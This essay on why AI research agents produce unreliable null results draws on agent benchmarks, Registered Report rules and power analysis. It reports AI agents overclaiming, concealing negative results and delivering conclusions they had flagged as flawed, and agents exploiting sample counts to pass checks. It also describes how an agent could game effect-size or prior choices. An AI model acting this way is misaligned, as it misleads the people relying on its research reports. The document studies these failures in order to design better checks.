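The agents in the shadow evaluations had plenty of encouragement to ask whether their tests were good enough when results were disappointing. They could send drafts to three outside reviewing tools and to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The separate reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and several of its criticisms matched those that the human experts made later. For example, it objected that a null result on six hand-designed statistics did not show that no useful signal existed.

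The agents responded with follow-up experiments, narrower claims and more caveats, but neither started over. David Africa, who co-wrote the original persona paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". After its early null, the persona agent used more computing power to repeat the negative finding on larger models and a different model family. A broken experiment would also produce repeated nulls, so these repeats couldn't show that the test would have detected the effect.

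The human graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The setup may have contributed, since it required a paper and offered no way to abstain. When an agent has run out of ideas but must submit something, a negative result is the easiest paper to write honestly. Designers could avoid this by accepting "inconclusive" as an answer, though an agent could abuse that option too.

The most common failure in AutoResearchEval was noticing a serious flaw and delivering the conclusion anyway. The judge found this in 82.5% of runs, and the slip and text-mechanism experiments are both examples. An agent that reported a null had therefore often already written down the reason to distrust it. Fei and colleagues suggest that the surrounding software could reject a report if the agent has called its own result uninterpretable, until either the result or the claim changes. Their study does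 not test whether this would help, and an agent under such a rule might learn to write milder reviews of its own work.

The agents in the shadow evaluations were conscientious in other ways. Subagents misstated results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The persona agent tested a rival method with an equal training budget, and the comparison overturned the agent's main claim. When a later experiment seemed to reverse the negative finding on tabular data, the other agent checked the statistics and found an error. GPT-5.6 Sol preregistered its hypotheses and reported that they had failed. Careful reporting evidently does not prevent an agent from running experiments that could not have found anything.

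### Overclaiming may be the larger problem

The same faults can also produce false successes. One AutoResearchEval agent reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4% at forecasting a building's energy use. The network had barely learned anything, and the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. Another agent highlighted a 9.8-fold improvement in object detection when both of its detectors were close to useless. The judge found exaggerated claims or concealed negative results in 78.1% of runs, close to the rate of the most common failure.

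The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* argues that underpowered designs mostly turn noise into claimed discoveries, whereas in the earlier arithmetic an underpowered study usually comes out null. These can both be true. An underpowered experiment tends to yield a null when the agent reports honestly, but an agent that p-hacks, or compares two averages without any significance test, can get a positive result from almost any noisy experiment. The judge recorded many conclusions drawn without proper statistics.

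AutoResearchEval doesn't show whether uninformative null results or overclaiming is more frequent. None of its 45 patterns is specifically for null results from experiments that could not have worked, and the cases above come from five different patterns, including poor planning, confirmation bias and uncritical acceptance of results. Overclaiming has its own pattern, so it is easier to count. It may well be the bigger problem for today's agents, and a buyer who focused only on null results would miss a great deal.

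### No study tested the reward

All four studies used existing models instead of training their own, and they give no details of the rewards the developers had used. AutoResearchEval scored its runs partly on whether the conclusion agreed with the published one, so its scores were not result-blind. The slip experiment earned about 0.09 out of 1 and the grasping experiment 0.11. On the open-ended tasks, the agents never saw the scoring rules, so they had no incentive to seek or avoid a null.

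The studies show that agents produce uninformative nulls, but not that a result-blind reward causes them. The agents might have learned this behavior in earlier training, or they might be poor at judging when a test is good enough. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model under two different rewards, one given only for supported hypotheses and one given equally for every result, then compare how often each copy's experiments could have detected a known effect.

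## What Registered Reports require before a null result counts

Soon after Registered Reports were introduced, critics worried that they would encourage careless null results, and asked why researchers would run their experiments carefully if a journal had already guaranteed publication. Chambers, Feredoes and colleagues (2014) replied in *Instead of “playing the game” it is time to change the rules* that they were optimistic about scientists' wish to make true discoveries, and that careless work would also make a study fail the quality checks required for final acceptance. An agent in training may have no wish to discover anything, so the checks have to prevent careless work on their own.

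### How the rule developed

Christopher Chambers of Cardiff University announced the format at the journal Cortex in 2013. In his editorial, *Registered reports*, he promised to publish approved studies whatever their results, "pending quality checks and a sensible interpretation of the findings". He set a minimum statistical power of 90% but did not describe the checks, and left the detailed guidelines for later.

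When AIMS Neuroscience launched Registered Reports in May 2014, Chambers and colleagues told authors to include "outcome-neutral conditions" to ensure that their methods could test the hypothesis. Their examples were positive controls, manipulation checks and the absence of floor and ceiling effects, which push scores so close to the bottom or top of the scale that no difference can show. The journal would not accept a plan without such conditions or publish a finished study that failed a critical one. When Chambers et al. (2017) introduced the format at the European Journal of Neuroscience, they required a study to pass these checks, follow the approved plan and draw conclusions that the evidence supports before final acceptance.

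Many journals now describe outcome-neutral criteria in nearly the same words. Taylor & Francis's *Guidance on submitting a Registered Report* has Stage 2 reviewers decide whether the data can test the hypotheses "by satisfying the approved outcome-neutral conditions". The same phrase appears in TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines* and in the Society for Research in Child Development's *Reviewer Guidelines for Registered Reports*, written for its journal Child Development. Springer Nature's October 2024 author guidelines, *Registered reports*, also allow other quality checks if they are "orthogonal to the experimental hypotheses", meaning unrelated to whether those hypotheses are true. This agreement is weak evidence that the rule works, because the journals seem to have copied a common template.

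### One study, from plan to publication

The fullest version of the rule comes from Peer Community In (PCI) Registered Reports, a researcher-run platform that reviews Registered Reports independently of journals. Under its Stage 1 criterion 1E, reviewers consider whether the authors have planned "sufficient outcome-neutral conditions" for the results to answer the research question. These checks must be "designed prior to knowledge of the results" and independent of the main hypotheses.

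Suppose researchers submit the larger version of the worked-example study, with 500 problems under each set of instructions and 91% power to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Reviewers judge the power under a separate criterion, 1C, which covers the soundness of the methods.

A power calculation assumes that the experiment runs as intended, so the researchers add three checks under 1E. Accuracy under the old instructions must fall between 40% and 80%, to leave room for improvement. A log of the model's inputs must show the worked example in all 500 prompts that should contain it. The model will also answer another 500 problems under instructions that earlier research found to raise accuracy by 15 points, and the analysis must detect that improvement. Reviewers may ask for stricter limits or further checks. Once they are satisfied, they accept the study in principle and the researchers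 register the plan.

The study then finds an accuracy of 60% under the old instructions and 61% under the new ones, with a p-value of 0.75. At Stage 2, reviewers apply criterion 2A, "whether the data are able to test the authors' proposed hypotheses". If the three checks have passed, the null result is good evidence against an improvement of ten points, and the platform recommends the paper for publication. If the log shows that the script dropped the worked example, the same result is no evidence at all. If the control fails, with the model scoring only 62% under instructions that should have brought it to 75%, something in the experiment is hiding improvements, even if nobody yet knows what.

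If the researchers check the log and find the fault after 20 problems, they can ask the editor at once for permission to correct it, and the editor may approve a minor change while keeping the acceptance in place. PCI Registered Reports requires them to ask before they finish collecting data. For a more substantial change, they must withdraw the study and submit a new Stage 1 plan. Researchers who expect these checks therefore have a practical reason to run them early.

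### What makes a check neutral

"Independent of the hypotheses" can be stated more exactly. A check is outcome-neutral if, for a given design,

probability of passing, if the hypothesis is true = probability of passing, if the hypothesis is false.

Passing such a check is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. Rejecting every study that fails therefore raises the proportion of working experiments a journal publishes without changing the proportion of true hypotheses. In the earlier case, 30% of experiments have a silent fault. If the rest have 95% power and half of all hypotheses are true, a null result without a check leaves a 25% chance that the effect exists. A neutral check that catches every faulty experiment lowers that chance to 5%.

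The required range for accuracy under the old instructions is outcome-neutral. That condition includes no worked examples, so the study is equally likely to pass this check whether or not worked examples help.

Suppose a reviewer asks for a similar-sounding check, that accuracy under the new instructions be at least 65%, to prove that the model was capable of the task. The study would pass about 99% of the time if worked examples help, when the true accuracy is 70%, but only about 1% of the time if they don't, when it is 60%. Passing therefore depends on whether the hypothesis is true, which makes the check a disguised test of it.

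This check would bring back publication bias. If a journal published 100 such studies, half of them testing a true hypothesis, about 48 papers would report an effect and 52 would report a null, and about 47 of the nulls would be correct. If the journal instead required 65% accuracy under the new instructions, it would publish about 50 papers, 91% of which would report an effect. It would reject nearly all the correct nulls, giving poor data quality as the reason. The journal could make this mistake while following every other rule of the format, including the rule that reviewers must fix the checks in advance.

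Even the example checks that journals recommend can go wrong in this way. With easier problems, the model might score 85% under the old instructions and 95% under the new ones if the worked example helps. A ceiling check that fails the study when either score exceeds 90% would reject nearly every study if the example helps and almost none if it doesn't. Applying the check only to the score under the old instructions solves the problem.

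A check that is equally likely to pass whether or not the effect is real can still bias the main test if both use the same data. Suppose a study passes only if accuracy under the old instructions is at or below 60%, and their true accuracy is 60%. About half of all studies pass, whether or not worked examples help. But in those studies the old instructions scored low by chance, so the new ones look better by comparison. When there is no real effect, this selection raises the rate of false positives in the predicted direction from 2.5% to about 5%. Accepting a wide range of scores, such as 40% to 80%, avoids this because chance alone almost never takes the score outside it.

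*Registered Reports Q&A for Editors* requires checks to be independent of the study's primary outcome measures. This would rule out all the bad checks above. Read literally, it would also rule out the harmless check on accuracy under the old instructions, because accuracy is the primary outcome, even though journals recommend checks of that kind. Researchers could satisfy both the requirement and the journals' recommendation by testing for floor and ceiling effects on a separate set of problems.

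### Why the checks must come first

Even a neutral check can cause bias if someone chooses it after seeing the results. Suppose a sound study could face any of ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of failing by accident. The chance that at least one fails is 40%. An editor who dislikes a null result could search for a failed check and reject the paper because of it, without searching as hard when they like the result. Authors could report only the checks that passed, as the behavioral ecologists seem to have done with their tests for differences between groups.

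Journals rely partly on trust to prevent researchers from registering a finished study. Taylor & Francis requires authors to certify that they collected all data other than pilot data after acceptance in principle, and to share time-stamped raw data and a log of the collection dates. Chambers and colleagues argue that registering a finished study would be fraud, and usually a poor strategy as well, because reviewers tend to ask for changes to the procedure that researchers can't make once the experiment is over.

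PCI Registered Reports also accepts studies of existing data and grades them by how much the authors could already know. At Level 6, the data do not exist yet. At Level 1, the authors have the data and may have looked at the key variables, but they certify that they have not run the planned analyses. They could easily have noticed whether scores were near the ceiling, so a ceiling check at Level 1 is weaker evidence than one at Level 6. The platform usually requires extra safeguards at the two lowest levels, such as a stricter threshold for significance or an analyst who does not know which condition is which.

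### When a study fails its checks

The Center for Open Science sets a minimum definition of the format on its page *Registered reports*. A journal may withdraw acceptance in principle only for "failings of quality assurance", departures from the plan, or unclear reporting that the authors cannot fix, and not because of the outcomes.

The penalty for a failed check varies. The 2014 rule barred publication after a critical failure. The Center for Open Science uses almost the same text, but says that journals "can" reject such a study and will "generally" refuse a plan that has no checks. PCI Registered Reports is more lenient still. It accepts that some designs allow no such checks, and it expects failure of a crucial one to lead to rejection only "in severe circumstances". Taylor & Francis and SRCD have reviewers assess whether the data satisfy the agreed conditions, but attach no specific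 penalty to failure.

Leniency makes statistical sense because a positive control usually relies on a significance test, which can miss a real effect. If a study has three independent controls, each with 90% power, then 27% of sound studies will fail at least one, and an automatic rejection rule would discard them. This would be wasteful, but it would not cause publication bias, because the loss would fall equally on positive and null results. Researchers can reduce the loss by giving the controls more power, as in the worked-example study, where the control has about 99.9% power.

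But editors who can excuse a failed control can also do so selectively. At Stage 2 they know the results, and they may be more willing to excuse the failure when the finding is exciting than when it is null. The Stage 1 plan could prevent this by stating what the authors will do after each failure, such as repeating the run once or reporting the main result as uninterpretable. Publishing a failed study with that label, rather than rejecting it, lets other researchers learn which procedure did not work.

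Journals treat unclear evidence differently from failed checks. At PCI Registered Reports, the final decision doesn't depend on how clear the evidence turns out to be. The planned study must be strong enough, but the authors still get their paper if the data leave the question open. They don't have the same protection if they cut the study short. According to ASHA's *How do I avoid receiving a negative outcome*, changes that weaken the design, for example by reducing its power, will probably lead to a negative decision. Running 50 problems per condition after promising 500 would be such a change.

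The checks that nobody thought to include leave a more serious gap. PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers* forbids editors to reject a finished study because of new concerns about its methods or rationale. This stops a reviewer who dislikes the result from raising new objections to the design, but it also protects studies with real flaws. For example, the arithmetic problems might all be either trivial or impossible for the model, so that no instruction could change the score. A reviewer who notices this only at Stage 2 can insist on a more modest conclusion but can't have the study rejected. The dropped worked example is easier to deal with because it also breaks the registered procedure, but without the log nobody may notice it.

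Under the Taylor & Francis guidance, authors may also withdraw a study after acceptance in principle, whether because of a major technical error or because they want to publish elsewhere. The journal then publishes a notice with the title, the authors' names, the abstract of the plan and a brief reason for the withdrawal. Authors can't withdraw only one of several planned experiments and publish the rest. These rules make it harder to hide an unwelcome result by claiming a technical failure, though they don't stop an author from giving a false reason.

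### Evidence that the rule works

By 2021, three journals where Chambers edited Registered Reports (Cortex, the European Journal of Neuroscience and Royal Society Open Science) had a Stage 2 rejection rate of zero. Perhaps the threat of rejection made authors careful, or Stage 1 review removed the weak studies. Editors may also have published some studies that failed their checks, or authors may have withdrawn them before they could be rejected. The rate alone cannot show which explanation is right.

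There seems to be no published count of how often authors specify outcome-neutral checks, how often the checks fail, or what editors do when they fail. Outsiders would have struggled to make one in 2018, when only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted the format required authors to make their accepted plans public. By 2021, 87% of the 213 journals with published policies required this, so an audit should now be feasible. It would need to compare each plan with the finished paper and record each promised check, its result, and what the authors concluded.

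In a Center for Open Science study, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) found that Registered Reports received higher average ratings than ordinary papers on all 19 quality criteria. The advantage was clearest for rigor of methods and overall paper quality, though there was no clear difference in novelty or creativity. Raters who were neutral or skeptical about the format judged the papers similarly.

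But those ratings reflect everything about the format, including its self-selected authors, stricter rules on sample size and early criticism from reviewers. Any of these could raise the ratings without help from outcome-neutral checks. A more direct test would take null results from Registered Reports with and without positive controls and repeat the studies on a larger scale. If the controls work, nulls from studies that had them should be overturned less often.

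### Who decides what is sufficient

Neutrality has a fairly precise meaning, but criterion 1E also requires the checks to be "sufficient", and no formula determines what is sufficient. A check that the output file exists is neutral but nearly useless, because a broken experiment passes it as easily as a working one. Authors who want an easy acceptance have a reason to propose checks like this, and reviewers may disagree about which ones to accept.

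When 30% of experiments are broken and the checks catch only two-thirds of them, there is about a 15% chance that an effect exists despite a null result, compared with 5% if the checks caught them all. A null result accepted by a lenient reviewer can therefore be three times as likely to be wrong as one accepted by a demanding reviewer, even though both applied the same criterion.

PCI Registered Reports covers fields from physics to the humanities, and argues that their standards of evidence differ too much for a universal threshold. That is a reasonable argument for relying on expert judgment. Reviewers make this judgment before anyone knows the results, so a lenient reviewer is equally lenient toward positive and null findings. This protects the literature from publication bias, but not from null results caused by faulty experiments. To prevent those, reviewers have to ask which faults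 are likely in a particular experiment and whether the proposed checks would reveal them.

Some fields have no known effect that could serve as a positive control. For observational studies, PCI Registered Reports suggests measuring some established fact in parallel, to confirm that the instruments are sensitive enough. Its model is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to search for signs of life on Earth. Since Earth has life, finding nothing would have revealed a weakness in the instruments or the method.

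A known case of this kind is not always available, especially for a new method or question. PCI Registered Reports may then accept a plan without outcome-neutral checks and recommend the finished paper even if it reports a null. Reviewers can still examine the design and sample size, but reading a plan will not reveal a bug in the code that later carries it out. A null from such a study is therefore no more reliable with respect to silent faults than a null from a study that was not a Registered Report.

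## Statistical power and the smallest effect worth detecting

Statistical power is the easiest quality criterion to check in advance and the easiest to automate. Unlike future bugs, an inadequate sample size is visible in the research plan. But the power calculation needs an effect size, and an agent that chooses its own can make almost any study look large enough.

### How many observations a study needs

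When researchers compare the averages of two groups, they often express the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The number of observations needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d².

Here z₁ depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 for the usual two-sided test at 5%. The term z₂ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. For a *d* of 0.5, the formula gives about 63 observations per group at 80% power and 84 at 90%. An exact calculation, which accounts for having to estimate the standard deviation from the same data, gives 64 and 86.

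The effect size enters as a square, so halving it quadruples the sample. The same holds, nearly enough, for percentages. If a language model solves 60% of problems under the old instructions, a study with 90% power needs these numbers under each set of instructions:

| Improvement to detect | Problems per condition |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 105 |
| 10 points | about 470 |
| 3 points | about 5,500 |

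Raising power from 80% to 90% adds about a third to the sample and halves the chance of missing the effect. Planning to detect a 3-point effect instead of a 10-point one requires nearly 12 times the sample. A study's sample size therefore depends mostly on the effect size chosen in the plan.

### Justifying the effect size

The smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) is the smallest effect that would matter for the question, and it is best justified by reasons from outside the experiment. Suppose the worked example makes each request to the model slightly more expensive, and the buyer would pay that price for a three-point improvement but not for a smaller one. The SESOI is then three points, whatever the true effect is. A theory can also set the SESOI if it predicts an effect of at least a certain size.

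Earlier results are a weaker basis for the target effect size because published effects tend to be too large. Springer Nature's author guidelines, *Registered reports*, therefore require authors to base the power analysis on the lowest available or meaningful estimate. The journal Global Environmental Psychology, on a page also titled *Registered reports*, lists over-optimistic power analyses among the common faults of submissions and warns that pilot data alone are unlikely to justify a target effect size. In the small worked-example study, for instance, a significant estimate is roughly twice the true improvement of 10 points. An agent that planned its main study around 20 points would use about 105 problems per condition and report 90% power, but its power to detect the true 10-point improvement would be about 33%.

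An agent could also choose a large SESOI just to collect less data. If it earns the same reward for every result and only has to show 90% power, it could declare that nothing below 20 points matters and collect about 98% less data than a 3-point SESOI would require. A program checking the power calculation would find no error, because the calculation would be correct. The buyer can prevent this by setting the SESOI before the agent designs the study. At PCI Registered Reports, reviewers judge the rationale for the SESOI at Stage 1.

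Journals set different minimums for power, none of which means much unless someone also examines the effect size. Springer Nature requires 90% for every planned test, while Cambridge University Press' *Registered Report Guidelines* for one of its journals require 80%. SRCD's example of an acceptable justification is 80% power to detect a *d* of 0.3, which requires about 175 people per group. Lecture slides from Aarhus University, also titled *Registered reports*, quote a journal that lowers the default significance threshold from 5% to 2%. At 90% power and a *d* of 0.5, that change raises the sample from about 85 to about 105 per group.

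### Why adequate power and a p-value above 0.05 are not enough

A study can have adequate power and find no significant effect without ruling out an effect worth caring about. Suppose a study has 64 observations per group, which gives it 80% power to detect its SESOI of *d* = 0.5. It observes a *d* of 0.3, with a p-value of about 0.09. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.59, so an effect of 0.5 is still quite compatible with the data.

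An equivalence test determines whether the data rule out effects as large as the SESOI. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against an effect of +0.5 and one against −0.5, and concludes that any effect is too small to matter only if both are significant. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies between −0.5 and +0.5. In the example, the test against +0.5 gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the study is inconclusive.

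With 64 observations per group, any observed *d* below about 0.35 is non-significant, but an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.5 succeeds only below about 0.21. Non-significance is therefore a weaker standard for claiming a null result. If the true effect is exactly 0.5, relying on non-significance wrongly dismisses it 20% of the time, while the equivalence test does so at most 5% of the time.

The equivalence test is stricter than the ordinary test but needs a sample of nearly the same size. If there is truly no effect, it has about a 76% chance of success with 64 observations per group and a 90% chance with about 88. The ordinary test needs 86 per group for 90% power.

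Equivalence tests also identify effects that are real but trivial. With 5,000 observations per group, an observed *d* of 0.05 is significant (*p* ≈ 0.01), and its 90% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.08. The effect probably exists, but it is far below a SESOI of 0.5.

Researchers can also support a null with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the null hypothesis and a rival hypothesis predicted the data. Here, they calculate it from the observed effect, not just from whether the test was significant. Springer Nature asks authors who use this method to collect data until the Bayes factor reaches 6 in favor of either hypothesis. Global Environmental Psychology considers it a fault to infer a null from a non-significant result without proposing a method such as this.

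But an agent can manipulate a Bayes factor too, because calculating it requires specifying how large the effect is likely to be under the rival hypothesis. Suppose a study has 64 observations per group and an observed *d* of 0.1. If the rival hypothesis predicts effects distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the Bayes factor in favor of the null is about 2.6, which is inconclusive. If it predicts implausibly large effects, with a standard deviation of 2, the same data give a Bayes factor of about 9.7, which exceeds the journal's threshold. Springer Nature therefore requires authors to specify the distribution in advance.

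### VERITAS and its automatic labels

Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026), in *VERITAS*, built a power requirement into a working research agent. Their system tests medical hypotheses on heart and brain scans. Language models in the roles of principal investigator, imaging specialist and statistician plan an analysis, have a separate program outline organs or tumors on the scans, and write and run the statistical code. A fixed rule then labels the result:

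| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | p below 0.05, effect in the predicted direction |
| REFUTED | p of 0.05 or more with power of at least 80%, or a significant effect in the opposite direction |
| UNDERPOWERED | p of 0.05 or more with power below 80% |
| INVALID | the data cannot test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed |

The agents never see this label. They give their own verdict of yes, no or inconclusive, so that Stoffl and colleagues can compare each verdict with what the agent's statistics warranted.

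The rule bases power on the SESOI and the actual number of patients, not on the observed effect. Power calculated from the observed effect adds no information beyond the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has an "observed power" of about 50%, whatever the sample size.

The benchmark contains 64 hypotheses, half about heart disease (150 patients) and half about brain tumors (501 patients). The researchers chose 37 as expected positives, 16 as negatives or cases of no effect, and 11 that were underpowered or impossible to test. The system attempted each hypothesis ten times. One version used small open models, and the other used GPT-5.2, a frontier model at the time, with a smaller model. The accuracy figures cover the 59 testable hypotheses.

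| | Local models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label (majority of runs) | 67.8% | 76.3% |
| Correct verdict (majority of runs) | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Runs completed | 78.1% | 87.5% |
| REFUTED labels that were wrong | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Yes verdicts without a SUPPORTED label | 7.2% | 20.0% |

The best single models in the two classes got 66.1% and 76.3% of verdicts right. The heart hypotheses were mostly easy, and both versions labeled about 90% of those runs correctly. On the brain tumor hypotheses, which often needed survival analysis or several control variables, the frontier version got 50.7% of labels right and the local version got 36.7%.

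The UNDERPOWERED label helped separate inconclusive null results from refutations. One hypothesis compared 13 patients who had a certain genetic change with 86 who did not, which gave a power of 38%. In most runs, both the frontier and the local version refrained from calling it refuted. Across the six hypotheses meant to be underpowered, the frontier version assigned the correct label in 81.7% of runs. If Stoffl and colleagues had counted underpowered nulls as refutations, measured accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points for the frontier models and 3.6 for the local ones. A benchmark that ignores power can therefore reward unjustified conclusions and make a system look slightly more accurate.

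The choice of SESOI affected whether null results were labeled refuted or underpowered. In one comparison of 30 patients with 30 others, the agents calculated a power of 48% for a *d* of 0.5 and flagged the study as underpowered. The benchmark's SESOI for that hypothesis was 0.8, which gave the same study a power of 86%. Across the benchmark, a strict SESOI of 0.2 for group differences produced 14 refuted and 13 underpowered hypotheses, while a loose SESOI of 0.8 produced 23 and 4. Both produced 32 supported hypotheses. Stoffl and colleagues regard this sensitivity as limited, which is fair when the benchmark's designers set the SESOI. But a self-interested agent that set its own could turn most of its underpowered nulls into refutations without collecting more data.

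Stoffl and colleagues cite work on equivalence testing as the forerunner of their labels, but their rule uses a power condition, which is a weaker standard. It would label the study with 64 observations per group REFUTED. With 30 patients per group and a SESOI of 0.8, it would do the same for an observed *d* of 0.5, even though the 90% interval, from 0.07 to 0.93, would include the SESOI. Replacing the power condition with an equivalence test would fix this without requiring extra data from the agent.

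### A power gate cannot see faulty code

The wrong refutations in VERITAS have a different cause. The reference labels come from the same patients that the agents analyzed, so a correct analysis should nearly always reproduce them. Bad luck in sampling can't explain why 24.2% of the local version's refutations were wrong. Stoffl and colleagues attribute these errors to weak code that produced null or invalid statistics for true hypotheses with plenty of power. Better models halved the rate, which fits that explanation. (Single models on the same benchmark had rates between 6.7% and 15.3%, but those come from different pools of completed runs.)

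A power calculation uses only the significance threshold, the sample size and the SESOI, so its result doesn't change if a script mistakenly drops the worked example from every prompt. More data can make the conclusion worse, because the VERITAS rule would usually label this broken experiment UNDERPOWERED with 50 problems per condition but REFUTED with 500.

Analysis choices can have the same effect even when the code runs as intended. One hypothesis held that tumors without a mutation in the IDH gene show more of the bright tissue that takes up contrast dye. The difference is among the strongest in the benchmark, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸ across 495 patients and a power above 99%. Yet in four of the five runs that Stoffl and colleagues describe, the frontier version reported no effect. The agents had adjusted the comparison for tumor grade, thinking it might distort the result. But tumors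 without the mutation are mostly of the highest grade, and tumors of that grade show the most bright tissue. Adjusting for grade removed the route through which the mutation makes a difference, and the p-value rose to 0.59. (The fifth run failed because the agent filled in a results file incorrectly.)

The study had enough patients, so checking its power could not have revealed the problem. Someone could notice it only by questioning the adjustment or running the analysis on a case with a known answer.

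### When each observation is a training run

To test a change to how a model is trained, machine learning researchers have to train the model with and without the change and compare the results. A number called the seed controls the model's random starting values and the random order of its training data, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different scores. The sample size is therefore the number of seeds, not the number of test questions. Testing one pair of trained models on a million questions compares those two models precisely, but it can't show whether the next pair would differ in the same direction.

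The AI company Prime Intellect studied how agents cope with this noise in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, which describes 153 runs by agents built on 18 models, some lasting up to eight days. Each agent had eight graphics processors and no internet access, and had to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. (Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on.) The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps and the best human recipe needed 2,600. The best agent's recipe, from an agent running Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726.

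Most models found similar ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the difference between them to how they ran experiments. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after a single seed, took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad, and discarded gains too small to set a record alone. Grok 4.5 twice discarded row normalization, a useful technique, because of scaling bugs in its own code. More seeds would not have helped, because every run would have contained the bug.

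Kimi K3 handled a similar failure better. When an optimization method gave a loss of 4.79, against about 3.31 for the usual method, it built a small artificial problem and found that the method failed there too. It then found the fault, fixed it and tried again. The loss fell to 3.57, which was still far too high, and the agent rejected the method, now with reason to trust the code behind the null result.

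The study's rules make it possible to estimate how many seeds an agent needed. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds and achieve an average loss below 3.27859, a margin of 0.00141 below the target. Prime Intellect says that an agent would meet this threshold by luck about once in a thousand attempts. If the averages are normally distributed, that probability corresponds to a margin of 3.09 standard errors, so the standard error of an eight-run average would be about 0.00046 and the standard deviation between seeds about 0.0013. Prime Intellect does not report these two estimates, which are inferred from the rule.

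Suppose a change to the recipe lowers the loss by 0.001, and the agent runs a one-sided test at 5%:

| Seeds per recipe | Chance that the better recipe looks worse | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 14% |
| 3 | 17% | 24% |
| 8 | 6% | 46% |
| 29 | 0.2% | 90% |

An agent that tries each idea once and drops it if the result looks worse would discard nearly three in ten improvements of this size. An agent that ran eight seeds per recipe and required statistical significance would still miss the improvement more than half the time. If the agent had already run the old recipe on a great many seeds, about 15 runs of the new one would be enough to detect the improvement.

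Agents can also reduce the noise. Prime Intellect had given them a slightly high estimate of the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured it itself. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss much less than switching seeds does, which the instructions had deliberately left out. The small variation that remains with a fixed seed occurs because the processors do not repeat their calculations exactly. Several agents then compared recipes on shared seeds.

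Pairing helps to the extent that a seed that is lucky for one recipe is also lucky for the other. If the correlation between their losses is *r*, then

pairs needed = seeds per recipe without pairing × (1 − *r*).

If the correlation within pairs is 0.5, an agent needs about 15 pairs instead of 29 seeds per recipe. If it is 0.9, the formula gives three pairs, but an agent that must estimate the noise from so few would need about five. Prime Intellect does not report the correlation. The small variation between identical reruns doesn't guarantee a high one, because a large change to the recipe could alter the course of training even from the same start. An agent should therefore measure the correlation before relying on it.

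The runs that measured noise were concentrated near the top of the results. This doesn't prove that measuring noise caused their success, since stronger models may do everything better. The comparison between models is also noisy. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart, while the best runs of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart in Prime Intellect's results table, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising run of each model, so the final records show each model near its best.

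Machine learning contests sometimes set separate requirements for the size of an improvement and the evidence for it. The instructions in *record submissions*, for a contest in training small language models, require an entry to beat the current record by at least 0.005 in loss and to show with a p-value below 0.01 that the improvement is real. The first condition works like a SESOI. At a given noise level, detecting an improvement of 0.005 takes one twenty-fifth as many seeds as detecting one of 0.001.

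### Stopping early without cheating

Fixing the sample size in advance can mean collecting more data than needed. After ten seeds, an agent may already have strong evidence, or very little chance of finding any. A sequential design lets researchers check the results along the way and stop early, but they have to decide in advance when to check and what results would make them stop.

Without such rules, repeated looks at the data raise the false positive rate. If there is no effect and a researcher tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. One standard correction for five looks uses a threshold of about 1.6% at each look, which keeps the overall rate at 5%. Prime Intellect fixed the number of seeds for a record claim partly because agents in its earlier experiments had exploited the number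 of samples to pass the test. Springer Nature and Cambridge University Press allow interim looks if authors state when they will inspect the data, correct for the repeated looks and set a final stopping rule.

For an agent with no stake in the result, giving up too soon is the bigger danger. The persona agent in the shadow evaluations dropped its main claim after one early null. Suppose a study plans 64 observations per group, the true *d* is 0.5, and the agent stops if the difference is zero or in the wrong direction. If it checks after 32 observations per group, it will wrongly stop about 2% of the time. If it checks after six, it will wrongly stop about 19% of the time. When there is no effect, checking after 32 would still end half of all studies at the midpoint and reduce the average amount of data collected by a quarter.

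The stronger agents in Prime Intellect's study similarly tested borderline ideas on three seeds and ran eight only when their noise estimate suggested it was worthwhile. They also returned to old negative results after changing other parts of the recipe. Claude Opus 5 reopened a setting it had already tuned and set a new record with it. Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped together even though each hurt on its own. These agents correctly treated their early null results as applying only to the recipe they had tested.

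Bayesian designs can stop when the evidence is strong enough in either direction. In SRCD's example, data collection continues until the Bayes factor exceeds 10 or the study reaches 200 subjects. Springer Nature also lets authors with limited resources set a maximum sample size, but only if an inconclusive result at that size would still be an important message for the field. Without such a condition, an agent could set a maximum of ten and stop there every time.

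### Reporting what the study could have detected

A researcher can also solve the sample-size formula for the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a study with a given sample would find with a stated power, usually 80%. With 64 observations per group, it is a *d* of about 0.5. An agent that reports this effect doesn't have to choose a SESOI, because readers can compare it with whatever effect matters to them.

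In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) study AI agents whose software tools sometimes return wrong data without an error message. Their monitor attaches a warning to suspicious results and lists other tools the agent could try. Across four models, it raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. They then ran control experiments to find out which parts of the warning mattered. In several of these they found no detectable difference, for instance between a warning that described the exact problem and a generic one.

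The paper's supplement gives minimum detectable effects of 17 to 19 percentage points for the controls with 114 pairs of runs and 23 points for one with 50 pairs. It warns that these nulls "cannot be interpreted as equivalence". A detailed warning might therefore be several points better than a generic one, and the study would have had little chance of detecting the difference.

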